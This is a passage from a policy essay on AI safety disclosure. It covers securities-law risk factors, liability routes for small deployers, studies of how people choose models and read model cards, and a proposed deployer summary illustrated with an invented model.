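The first problem is that the warning would apply to any company. "Consumer demand may fall" would probably not count as meaningful. But a company doesn't have to give numbers to avoid this problem. In April 2026 a New York federal judge dismissed a claim against MongoDB, a database company, partly because it had warned that customers might use its Atlas product more slowly than expected. The warning was specific enough because it named the product and gave some reasons. By the same standard, a developer could warn that "customers may manipulate agents that use our payment tool" without revealing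 how often it happens.

Sometimes a court does expect a number. Hesai, a maker of sensors for vehicles, warned that its profit margins would shrink as it sold more of its cheaper products. In February 2026 another New York federal judge let a claim proceed because the company hadn't disclosed how much lower the margins on those products were. An AI developer is in a similar position if it has measured a failure rate five times as high in other languages but writes only that "performance may be lower in other languages."

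A company can also mislead investors by describing something as a possibility after it has happened. Peloton warned that it might end up with excess stock, and shareholders plausibly alleged that it already had some. In a similar case in 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the safe harbor didn't protect warnings by the toy company Funko, because such wording implies that the problem hasn't occurred yet. An AI developer could mislead deployers in the same way by writing that "agents may sometimes make unauthorised payments" when its tests have already produced 14 of them.

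Specific warnings can also imply more than their author intended. Katten cites a court's example. A company that warns that "input prices may rise" reveals nothing about today's prices, but if it warns that the price of its main input may rise above $5, a reader could fairly conclude that the price is now below $5. Likewise, a warning that "failures could exceed 5% in some languages" suggests that the developer has measured the rate and found it lower. A developer that has never tested those languages would do better to say so.

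### Atkins's proposals

In his February 2026 speech, Atkins called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" and argued that the remedy depends on what the section is for.

If the risk factor section exists to tell investors what worries managers, the SEC or the company could publish a separate list of risks that affect most businesses, such as new laws, geopolitical conflict and natural disasters. The annual report would refer to that list and add only the risks particular to the company. If the section exists to defend against lawsuits, Atkins would change the liability directly. Under his suggested safe harbor, failing to disclose the effects of a publicised event would not be a material omission if the event was reasonably likely to affect most companies.

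Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) describes the responses the SEC received. The US Chamber of Commerce supported a safe harbor of this kind. Nasdaq asked for a rule defining risk factors as purely forward-looking, which might prevent claims like the one against Funko. The law firm Jones Day wanted the SEC to treat a company's choice of which risks to disclose as an opinion. Investors would then have to show that managers didn't believe the opinion or had left out facts.

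Many investors objected. The New York City Comptroller's office argued that "liability drives reliability". Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's oil fund, pointed out that when a danger is common to many companies, investors most need to know how exposed each one is and what it plans to do. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, agreed that boilerplate written out of fear of lawsuits is useless, but opposed replacing companies' own disclosures with a general list. Massachusetts's pension manager worried about the cost of collecting information from several places. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) adds that the list would work only if investors could easily find it and trusted that companies leaving generic risks out of their filings weren't hiding anything.

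The Norges objection seems the most important. In the refund example, a safe harbor for omissions would make it safer to leave out a widely known danger, so there would be less reason to publish a broad warning. It would not make it safer to publish a specific result. Companies could delete the paragraph on floods, but a company whose only factory stands beside a river would have no new reason to mention it, and might have less reason than before. The section would probably become shorter but contain about as much specific information, which would still help readers find the useful parts faster.

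Neither idea seems to have become a formal proposal yet. Haughey (2026) reported in *Securities Alert* that, as of 1 September, SEC staff expected to propose changes to "disclosure practices", but Haughey thought these were unlikely to come soon. The SEC had already proposed giving all but the largest public companies the lighter disclosure duties that now apply to the smallest. Since the smallest companies can leave risk factors out of the annual report, this proposal could affect more risk sections than either of Atkins's ideas. The next major proposal, on 13 November, dealt with executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

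### Who can sue over an AI safety statement

No single law governs what a developer says about safety. Several kinds of legal claim are possible, but most are of little use to a small deployer.

| Kind of claim | Who can bring it | Main limit for a small deployer |
|---|---|---|
| False statement under a state frontier AI law | State authorities | Concerns catastrophic risk |
| Securities fraud | Investors | Compensates only investors |
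| Consumer protection | Regulators, and buyers in some states | Easier to use against false claims than missing details |
| Failure to warn | People who suffer injury or property damage | Usually excludes purely financial losses |
| EU product liability | Individuals | Excludes businesses |
| Breach of contract | The deployer | Standard terms disclaim or cap liability |

California bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption is a useful precedent because it protects a developer whose honest forecast or measurement later proves wrong. But the state bans don't cover a false figure about refund fraud, even if it is deliberately false.

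Consumer-protection law covers ordinary product claims. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The FTC would have had a much harder case if Workado had called the detector "highly accurate". Such cases protect buyers from false numbers, but lawyers also learn from them that specific figures are easier to challenge than vague descriptions.

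A claim for failure to warn would suit a missing test result better, since it depends on whether a reasonable warning would have prevented the harm. However, US courts are still working out when software counts as a product, and this branch of law mostly compensates physical injury and property damage. A customer injured by an agent's dangerous advice about heating a home might have a claim, but a retailer that had paid out $5,000 in improper refunds probably would not.

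The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A maker is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless, and the instructions and warnings supplied with the product help determine how much safety people could expect. But according to the directive's preamble, a maker cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. This removes much of the benefit that broad warnings offer under US securities law.

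Makers can't exclude this liability by contract, but only individuals can claim under it, for harms such as injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. The retailer couldn't use it to recover refunds. A separate EU proposal on AI liability might have filled some of the gaps, but the European Commission abandoned it in early 2025.

The retailer's remaining option is a claim under its contract with the developer, but it has almost no power to negotiate the terms. Standard terms for software services usually offer the service "as is", disclaim warranties, and limit the provider's liability to roughly the last year's fees. Under that limit, a retailer paying $200 a month could recover at most about $2,400. The terms may also define the contract as the whole agreement, which makes it hard to rely on anything in the card. A developer can therefore publish a 7% failure rate in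 the card and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy in the contract. Courts rarely let a contract excuse deliberate fraud, but proving fraud would cost the retailer far more than it had lost.

### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

A lawsuit over self-driving cars illustrates how courts treat technical claims about AI. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued both companies, alleging that they had misled the market about the technology and the accident. In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan allowed important parts of the case to proceed.

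Cruise's executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy", and Cruise argued that the two meant the same thing. The judge disagreed, according to Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley. Investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car, which was true. "Level 4" is a defined term in an engineering standard, so the judge could compare the executives' statement with the definition. The judge let investors pursue their claim over "Level 4" but didn't decide whether the statement was false.

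The judge also compared Cruise's public account of the accident with what it had to report to regulators. Cruise had publicly suggested that the car stopped on impact, without mentioning the dragging. The difference was enough to support allegations that the company had knowingly or recklessly made false statements.

Pao and colleagues therefore advise AI companies to keep their statements to regulators, investors and customers consistent, record the evidence for each claim before making it, and watch for words such as "all" and "fully". Plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against an official definition. Pao and colleagues also note that courts often treat general remarks about safety as puffery, praise too vague for anyone to rely on.

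This is sound advice for a developer, but following it could leave the retailer worse off. "We work hard to keep agents secure" is plain, nontechnical and legally safe, but the retailer needs "Attack success rate of 7% within ten attempts", and a court could test every part of that statement. Developers can partly reconcile the two aims, because specific facts don't have to be technical. "Out of 200 people who tried to cheat the agent, 14 succeeded" is specific and plain, though it would not give the developer the legal safety that Pao and colleagues have in mind.

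The Cruise ruling also makes comparable disclosures legally riskier. If developers agreed on a standard definition of "attack success rate", the retailer could compare their cards, but courts could also use that definition to judge each developer's figure. A developer that keeps using its own definition avoids this risk.

A detailed card can also help the retailer by discouraging exaggerated advertising. If the card reports a 7% failure rate, the developer's sales staff can no longer safely describe the model as "secure against fraud", since anyone can compare the two. The developer can then either tone down the advertising or remove the result from the card. Lawyers may be tempted to remove the result, particularly while investors are paying attention. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023.

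### The case for documenting everything

Some researchers think openness and legal safety mostly don't conflict. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's legal exposure as well as helping outsiders.

Kierans and colleagues start from negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. US courts consider what is customary in an industry, but custom isn't decisive. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues infer that a voluntary standard, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks, can carry legal weight even if no law requires it. A developer that follows such a standard and keeps records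 can show that it took care.

The tugboat argument might also apply to refund agents. Suppose a developer could repeat its fraud test on each new version for $5,000, and each new version has a 5% chance of being much worse than the last, which would cost deployers $500,000. The expected loss is $25,000, five times the cost of the test. A court might find it unreasonable to skip the test even if every other developer skipped it too, and the developer's best defence would be a dated record of the test result.

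Kierans and colleagues also point to other dangerous industries. Research on nuclear security that included judges, lawyers and insurers concluded that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. Aviation requires detailed documentation of software throughout its life, which Kierans and colleagues believe has helped innovation there by making liability more predictable.

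All this supports keeping careful records more strongly than it supports publishing them, because an insurer or a judge can read a confidential file. A developer could document its tests thoroughly, show the records to its insurer and still give the retailer only a broad warning. Records can also hurt a developer that finds a serious failure and does nothing, because they prove that it knew. The argument for publication is strongest when the developer can't fix a failure itself but deployers can guard against it. Publishing the result then both prevents harm and shows that the developer gave a proper warning.

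### Three ways to change the incentive

Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk of publishing honest numbers, increase the legal risk of vague warnings, or have developers guarantee their results by contract. The first two can be compared using the invented figures from the refund example. Suppose that legal protection would cut the chance of a successful claim over a specific result from 1.5% to 0.1%, and that liability for omitting known failures would make a broad warning as legally risky as saying nothing.

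| Rule | Nothing | Broad warning | Specific result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $300,000 | $20,000 | $150,000 |
| Protection for specific results | $300,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Liability for omitting known failures | $300,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Both | $300,000 | $300,000 | $10,000 |

Protection alone makes disclosing the specific result the cheapest option, but only by $10,000. Writing up the result, or the embarrassment of publishing a bad one, could easily cost more than that. Protection would also need conditions, or it would shelter careless and selective testing. A developer should qualify only if it ran the test as described on the version that customers get, disclosed any other results from the same test, and corrected errors promptly. It would then be protected from claims that the failure rate in a particular shop was higher, but not from claims that it had invented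 the figure or hidden a worse one.

Liability for omissions changes the order by a wider margin, but it has two side effects. First, developers might list every small fault they had seen, for the same reason that companies write 14 pages of risk factors. Lawmakers could limit this by covering only failures that would matter to a reasonable deployer using the model for a purpose the developer advertises. Second, a developer wouldn't be liable for omitting a failure it never looked for. If not knowing about failures kept the cost of a broad warning at $20,000, some developers would stop testing. A rule on omissions therefore needs a duty to run basic tests, or it could leave deployers with less information than they have now.

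The two changes work best together, since protection gives developers a safe way to meet the duty that the omission rule creates. I expect most of the benefit would come from the omission rule, because it removes the easy option of vague wording.

A contractual warranty could work without new legislation. Suppose a developer promises that no more than 2% of attempted refund frauds will succeed, and agrees to cover losses beyond that. A retailer faces 2,000 attempts a year, with an average refund of $80. If the model's true failure rate is 1%, about 20 attempts will succeed, well below the promised limit of 40, and the developer will almost never pay. If the true rate is 5%, about 100 will succeed, and the developer will owe the retailer $4,800 a year. With 1,000 such customers, that comes to $4.8 million. The developer of the weaker model can't afford to make the same promise, so the retailer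 can treat the promise as evidence of a lower failure rate.

The two sides would argue about which refunds were fraudulent and whether the retailer's own instructions had made the agent too generous. The retailer might also raise its refund limit once someone else was covering the losses. A narrower warranty would avoid these disputes by covering only the published test. If an outside tester repeated the test on the same version and got a substantially worse result, every deployer would receive a credit, perhaps a month's fees.

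The threshold for "substantially worse" should allow for chance variation in both the developer's result and the outsider's. If the developer reported a 95% interval and the outsider ran an equally large test, chance alone would put the second result outside that interval about one time in six. Making the interval about 40% wider would reduce this to one in twenty, and only half of those cases would be unfavourable to the developer. Because no retailer will hire a lawyer to recover $200, the credit should also be automatic.

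## How small deployers choose models and use safety information

Even if a change in the law led the developer to publish its 7% result, the furniture retailer would benefit only if the retailer, or somebody acting for it, used the result. So it matters who reads a model card, when and why, as much as what the card contains.

### Four uses for the same information

When the retailer chooses a model, it may spend an afternoon comparing two or three. It needs a few results on refunds and customer data that it can set side by side. Knowing about a fault that all the models share doesn't help it choose.

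A fault that all models share matters a great deal when the retailer configures the agent, both before launch and whenever the model or the agent's tools change. If every model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in emails, an agent that reads emails shouldn't be able to pay out money. To configure the agent, the retailer needs to know the conditions of each test, the known failures, and which safeguards it has to switch on or build.

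Customers and insurers usually ask questions before signing a contract or at renewal. A hotel chain that wants 200 sofas may ask which model will handle its employees' details and who has tested it. An insurer may ask whether the agent can issue refunds without approval. The retailer needs a dated statement about a particular model version that it can pass on word for word. If it paraphrases a limited test result as "our agent resists fraud", it is making its own promise about the agent.

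After an incident, the retailer has only hours to respond. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, for example, staff need to know how to stop the agent, whether the developer already knows about the fault, whether another version avoids it, and whom to contact. If the leak affects customers in the EU, the retailer normally has 72 hours to notify a regulator. A card published at launch may not cover faults discovered later.

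### What people who pick models look at

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on model choice. It surveyed 95 people in April and May 2026 who had built software on models from Hugging Face. Respondents rated how much each of ten kinds of information mattered in selecting a model.

| Information | Share rating it critical |
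|---|---|
| Model size | 40% |
| Documentation | 38% |
| Licence | 35% |
| Benchmark results | 26% |
| Which model it derives from | 25% |
| Example code | 22% |
| Task label | 19% |
| Download figures | 14% |
| A known organisation | 13% |
| Likes | 8% |

Documentation ranked high, but the list included neither price nor safety test results, so the survey can't show how documentation compares with them. When respondents picked their three main worries about reusing a model, 42% chose performance that doesn't match the claims and 32% chose unclear or incomplete documentation. Fewer chose hidden bias (20%) or security flaws (19%). Only about one in 20 of the people invited took part, and those who did may care more about documentation than most.

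Respondents who found the documentation lacking described searching elsewhere, asking other users, running small tests or switching to another model. The retailer could search elsewhere or switch models fairly easily. The respondents mostly said that if a model they relied on turned out to have a flaw, they would test its behaviour and fix or replace it.

People who rate documentation as critical do not necessarily read it. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on other organisations' models. Five described looking up a model's ethical or robustness problems, while eight relied on their suppliers of models, data or services to have dealt with such problems. One said of choosing Meta, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." This reliance seems to conflict with the survey,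 where few people rated a known organisation as critical to their choice. One possible explanation is that people rely on a supplier's reputation without listing it among their reasons, which an hour-long interview about past projects is more likely to reveal.

Gao and colleagues also surveyed 86 practitioners, who rated poor documentation and a shortage of staff as the two most serious obstacles to preventing AI failures, at 4.26 out of 5 each. The survey covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, so it didn't measure how often people read up on a model's risks.

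In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 21 empirical studies and found that many practitioners glance at a document and then arrange to talk to the people who made the system. That works inside a company, but the retailer can't call a meeting with OpenAI, so the document itself has to contain the answers the retailer needs.

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people at organisations ranging from startups to Fortune 500 companies for *Results-Actionability Gap*. Most used models through an API. Their evaluations included informal "vibe checks", in which somebody tries the product and judges whether the answers seem right. Many teams collected evidence of failures but couldn't use it to improve their products, because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document retrieval or the model had caused them. A developer's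 test results could help narrow down the cause. For instance, if the model alone rarely invents a returns policy, a retailer whose agent often does should check its own instructions and files first.

None of these studies measures small deployers separately. Five of Gao and colleagues' interviewees worked at small organisations, but they were software builders, with skills that a business such as a furniture shop usually has to hire from outside. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey covers small firms, but it counts how many use AI and what they use it for, not how they chose a model or whether anyone opened a model card. The studies of software builders probably overstate how much small deployers read, since builders have more training and more reason to look.

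### Cost, customisation and hidden models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported on why US companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, were easy to customise and performed nearly as well as the best models.

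IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

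These are large companies with engineers who can evaluate a model themselves, so the retailer may not share their reasons. A small firm would presumably care about cost too, but being able to customise a model is less useful if nobody on its staff can do it. The committees also want Congress to support American alternatives, which gives them a reason to stress how attractive the Chinese models are.

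They also observe that a company can adapt an open model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from, which matters more to a small deployer than the ranking of motives. A retailer that buys a finished customer-service agent may therefore not know which model it uses, and so can't look up the model's card. If leaving a model is as slow as the six-month estimate implies, safety information that arrives after the choice is useful mainly for configuring the agent.

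### Whether a better card changes the choice

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether more documentation attracts users. It took place in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, so it reflects an earlier period. The researchers picked 42 fairly popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or a very short one. A Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and taking about 40 minutes. The researchers then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

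Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 48%, while the comparison models showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models, so the cards had no visible effect there. The results probably differ because the effect varies a lot between models and 42 models are too few to measure it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both batches and should have affected the comparison models too.

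The 29% rise in downloads doesn't show that developers used the safety information. The new cards described the whole model, including how to use it, and a developer who finds working instructions may download a model without looking at its limitations. Later evidence fits this. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on the same site and found that popular models had longer cards, more code examples and more links to GitHub and to research papers. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's popularity and the depth of its safety documentation. Users seem to prefer models that come with help getting them running, or else popular models attract people who write such help. Neither study gives a model's developer much reason to expect that describing its failures better would bring more users.

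Model cards have become more common. Liang and colleagues found that about 44% of models had one in October 2022, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports 67%. But the median card had only 238 words, which leaves little room for test results.

Safety information can change which model people choose, once they read it. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, asked 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts. Participants first chose from short descriptions. They then read about a real incident and the risks of both models, and could change their choice. Everyone did this twice, once with the risk sections of the original model cards and once with a report from RiskRAG, an AI system that assembles risks and remedies from similar models' cards and past incidents.

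With the original cards, 76% of developers and 62% of designers changed their choice, compared with 82% and 70% with RiskRAG's reports. These rates are high, but the researchers had deliberately paired models of similar quality, so participants gave up little by switching. No group read the incident without any risk information, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people would have switched anyway.

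The explanations that participants wrote are better evidence. After reading RiskRAG's reports, which tied risks to particular uses and suggested remedies, developers and designers named more relevant risks and weighed them better. Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choice of model, which may be the right response to learning that both models have serious faults. However, these participants were paid and were given the reports to read, while the retailer has to find the information and make time for it.

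### Buyers who ask for a form

Some public buyers ask suppliers directly for the information they need. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, offers its members an AI FactSheet for suppliers to fill in. The form covers a system's purpose, training data, test results and the conditions in which it works poorly. The supplier answers while it still wants the sale, and the official reads the answers while deciding what to buy. A completed form shows that a supplier will answer in that situation, but not that the answers changed what the agency bought.

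The US government is a much larger buyer. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies that when they buy large language models, they must obtain documents including an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card. The guidance carries out an executive order against ideological bias in AI, so an agency could follow it without learning anything about refund fraud or leaked addresses. Still, when a large customer asks for a card, the developer has a commercial reason to produce one, and smaller customers can read it if the developer publishes it.

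Hospitals had a stronger right to information. Under a federal rule that took effect at the start of 2025, makers of certified health-record software had to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, such as its intended use, its training data and its performance in outside tests. The information appeared in the software that staff already used, so it was close to the point of decision. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation.

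Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* (2025) that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, before the rule applied. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to have done these checks, which suggests that poorer hospitals depended more on what the supplier told them, much as the retailer does, and would have needed the information most. The survey can't show whether staff read the 31 facts once they had them.

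The retailer could send the GovAI form to a developer, but it probably wouldn't get an answer, because a customer paying $200 a month doesn't justify an hour of a salesperson's time the way a city's contract may. Small deployers would do better to reuse answers that larger buyers have already obtained, where those are public.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure fails almost everywhere, from mortgages to medical consent. Most people don't read the documents, many who do can't understand them, and those who understand them often can't apply them to an unfamiliar choice. Shortening the text doesn't solve this, because the choice is complicated and a short text leaves out the complications. Each document also competes with all the others for the reader's attention,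 which lawmakers miss when they consider one disclosure at a time. Besides a model card, the retailer receives terms from its payment processor, its landlord, its insurer and a dozen software suppliers.

On this view, mandated disclosure survives because it is easy for lawmakers to adopt and hard to oppose. When it fails, lawmakers tend to require more of it. It can also do harm by giving sellers the defence that they warned the buyer, and by replacing rules that would have made the product safer.

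Not reading the cards can be sensible, as a hypothetical calculation shows. With the 2,000 attempted frauds a year and $80 average refund from the warranty example, choosing a model that pays 4% of them instead of one that pays 1% would cost the retailer $4,800 a year. Reading three 300-page cards would take about 24 hours, or $1,200 of the owner's time at $50 an hour. If there is a 5% chance that the cards contain something that leads to the better choice, reading them is worth 5% of $4,800, or $240, which is far less than the $1,200 it would cost.

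By the same calculation, if the relevant results took ten minutes to find in each card, reading all three would cost $25, and even a 5% chance of a better choice would justify it. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil make a related argument in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They accept that many disclosure rules fail, but find that some succeed when people can use the information in a decision they already make, at the moment they make it, and when the discloser notices their response and changes its behaviour.

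Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example. From 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County displayed a letter grade in the window after an inspection. A diner can read the grade in a second and act on it by eating elsewhere. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. But Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the admissions in 2019 with more data, attributed the apparent fall largely to an earlier salmonella outbreak, and found no good evidence that the grades had improved health. The example is therefore much better evidence that people will use a simple grade than that using it makes them safer.

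Hygiene grades also have two advantages over model cards. A county inspector awards the grades, whereas developers write their own model cards. Diners also want roughly the same thing from any kitchen, but deployers use models for different tasks, and a model that is safe for writing product descriptions may be a poor choice for paying refunds. A single letter grade for each model would therefore be easy to read but often misleading. Grading models for a specific use, such as agents that pay out money, would avoid much of this problem.

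The sceptics are probably right about long cards written for everyone. Their argument is weaker for a short result shown where the retailer picks a model, and weaker still if it is someone's job to read it.

### The price that investors can rely on

Suppose a share would be worth $100 if the company faced no lawsuit, but its risk factors disclose a 10% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $30 a share. Professional investors read this and sell until the price is about $97. Someone who buys the share that afternoon pays the same price, which compensates them for the expected loss even if they haven't read the risk factors. This protection is imperfect, since Cohen and colleagues found that news in annual reports could take months to reach prices.

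The retailer gets no such discount. The weaker model pays out on 4% of fraud attempts instead of 1%, which adds $4,800 a year in fraud. If both models cost $200 a month, making the weaker one free would save the retailer only $2,400 a year, so the developer would also have to pay the retailer $2,400 a year to make up the difference.

More readers wouldn't produce the right price either. A lawsuit that costs $30 a share costs every shareholder the same amount per share, so one price can suit them all. But a model's weak resistance to refund fraud costs the furniture retailer thousands of dollars and costs nothing to a law firm that uses the model to summarise documents. A developer that charges both the same price can't compensate the retailer without also giving the law firm a discount for a risk it doesn't face.

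Economists have suggested another way for a few careful buyers to protect the rest. If enough of them read the terms and avoid bad products, the seller has to improve the product for everyone. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tested whether enough buyers read the terms by tracking visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, too few to make a seller improve its product.

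Large deployers may help small ones that use the same model. If a bank tests the model, finds a fault and threatens to leave, the developer may retrain the model, which would also help a small furniture retailer. The retailer gains nothing if the developer instead agrees to add a filter under the bank's contract alone. The bank also won't look for faults in tasks only the retailer needs, such as handling sofa refunds.

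### Who could read for the retailer

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises lawmakers to consider who is best placed to use the information that transparency rules produce. Others may be better placed to use it than small deployers are.

Cloud marketplaces, where customers rent models from several developers, are in the best position to give small deployers safety information because they can show a model's test results beside its price when customers are choosing. They could also refuse to list models without test results. But marketplaces earn money when customers use models, and the largest belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop their own models or have invested in companies that do. Ranking a partner's model last would therefore go against a marketplace's interests.

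An integrator, meaning a software company that builds agents for other businesses, knows what the retailer's agent can do and can spread the cost of reading over many clients. If reading three cards costs $1,200 and the integrator has 200 similar clients, each client's share is $6. But Gao and colleagues interviewed people who do this kind of work, and half of them relied on their suppliers. A client can at least ask which model is inside the product, which tests the integrator consulted and what it changed in response. An integrator that agreed to cover losses from improper refunds would have a stronger reason to read the cards than one that only answers questions.

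Insurance premiums could come closest to replacing the missing price. If an insurer covered refund fraud and charged the retailer $4,800 a year more for using the weaker model, the retailer could compare the models' fraud risk from two quotes. But the insurer would have to know how often each model fails in real shops. If developers replace models every few months, it can't learn this from past claims and would have to rely on the same test results as everyone else. Some insurers may prefer not to cover AI risks at all. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies.

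Independent trackers such as Gray Swan's can rank models, but their rankings don't account for the retailer's use of an agent to pay refunds in Spanish. The retailer also has to know that the tracker exists, so trackers would reach more small deployers if marketplaces and integrators displayed their results.

The retailer's cheapest way to read a 300-page card is to give it to an AI model and ask whether the developer tested agents that pay out money, under what conditions and with what result. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 7% of respondents already used chatbots to discover models. *HugSelect* (2026) proposes a more formal tool that would combine evidence on several criteria and explain its recommendation, because keyword searches and popularity are poor guides to a complicated choice.

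RiskRAG gives some idea of how well this might work. In a test on popular models' cards, its search step found about three quarters of the risks that the cards' writers had listed, but only about one in five of the risks it returned matched one on the original card. Some of the rest were real risks that the writers had left out, and a later step removes irrelevant ones. But RiskRAG fills gaps with risks from similar models, so the retailer can learn what to worry about without learning how this model performed.

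The main danger with any AI reader is that, when asked about refund fraud, it may give a sensible general answer even though the card contains no such test, and the retailer may mistake that answer for a finding. The retailer can guard against this by asking for the exact sentence and page, then checking that the sentence is there. The retailer should also ask the same questions about each model and accept "not reported" as an answer. An AI reader can reduce eight hours of reading to a few minutes, which removes much of the sceptics' objection to length, but it can't supply a failure rate that the developer never published.

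## What a safety disclosure for deployers should contain

Developers could add a summary of about two pages to the front of each system card, with the results that small deployers need. They would not have to rewrite the full card and would keep it for researchers, regulators and anyone else who wants the details.

A line belongs in the summary if it could change what a deployer does. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft NIST standard, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) likewise advise writers to focus on what readers will want to act on. By this test, results on biological weapons stay in the full card, and seven kinds of information go in the summary, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

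| Part of the summary | Finding behind it | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer tested and didn't test | A US agency found that readers of AI documents can't tell whether a missing fact is unknown or omitted | Weak: nobody has measured whether a "not tested" line changes decisions |
| A few results with their conditions | Hope and colleagues linked specific risk factors to larger market reactions and more useful analyst valuations | Moderate for investors; strong evidence that test conditions change results |
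| Known failures that remain | In Rao and colleagues' experiment, developers and designers weighed risks better when a report tied them to particular uses | Moderate: an experiment, but with paid readers |
| Safeguards for each way of buying access | Safeguards cut successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1% | Strong that safeguards matter; untested whether readers use the information |
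| What the deployer must do | Van der Maden and colleagues found teams that had evidence of failures but couldn't act on it | Weak: 19 interviews |
| Changes since the last version | Cohen and colleagues linked changed wording to later returns, and Lyle and colleagues linked it to lower uncertainty | Fairly strong for investors, though correlational |
| Contact and notice of new problems | None; a card published at launch can't list faults that somebody finds later | Weakest: reasoning alone |

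The disclosure's length is a judgment call, because nobody has compared two pages with five. Short documents do have an advantage, since diners read hygiene grades while almost no shoppers open a software licence.

Warnings that apply to nearly every model would go in a shared list outside the card, as Atkins has suggested for companies. Each entry would describe a danger and what any deployer should do about it. Developers would cite each entry by number and add their own test results, which answers Norges Bank's objection to a common list.

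Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a numbering scheme that would suit such a list. Each hazard would get an identifier such as ASH-2025-0023, made up of an abbreviation for "AI safety hazard", the year of discovery and a running number. Until a central body exists, they would let each developer assign its own numbers, but they admit this could produce overlaps and confusion. A single body should keep the list from the start, because a deployer would have trouble comparing two models if the same weakness had two numbers.

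### The summary filled in

Larch 3.1 is an invented model. Its developer sells access directly and through cloud marketplaces, and also lets people download the model. The summary, issued on 1 December 2026, might read:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tested | Agents that answer chats and emails, look up orders and pay refunds, in English and Spanish |
| Not tested | Phone calls, other languages, and copies that you have trained further |
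| Known failures that remain | The agent often believes customers who say that an employee has approved an exception. It sometimes obeys instructions in forwarded emails. |
| Safeguards | Bought from us: the filter for hidden instructions is on. Bought through a marketplace: the filter is off until you switch it on. Downloaded: no filter. |
| What you must do | Follow items 2 and 5 of the shared list (keep payment limits out of the agent's reach; show it one customer's orders at a time). Have your payment system check that an employee has recorded any exception. |
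| Changes since Larch 3.0 | We retrained the model to answer faster. Improper refunds in Spanish rose from 15 to 36 in 300 cases. We repeated every test. |
| Contact and notice | An email address that staff monitor every day. We will warn you within 24 hours of reproducing a new fault that lets agents pay out money or reveal personal data. You will have 30 days' notice before we change a filter and 90 days before we withdraw the model. |

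The results come in a fixed form:

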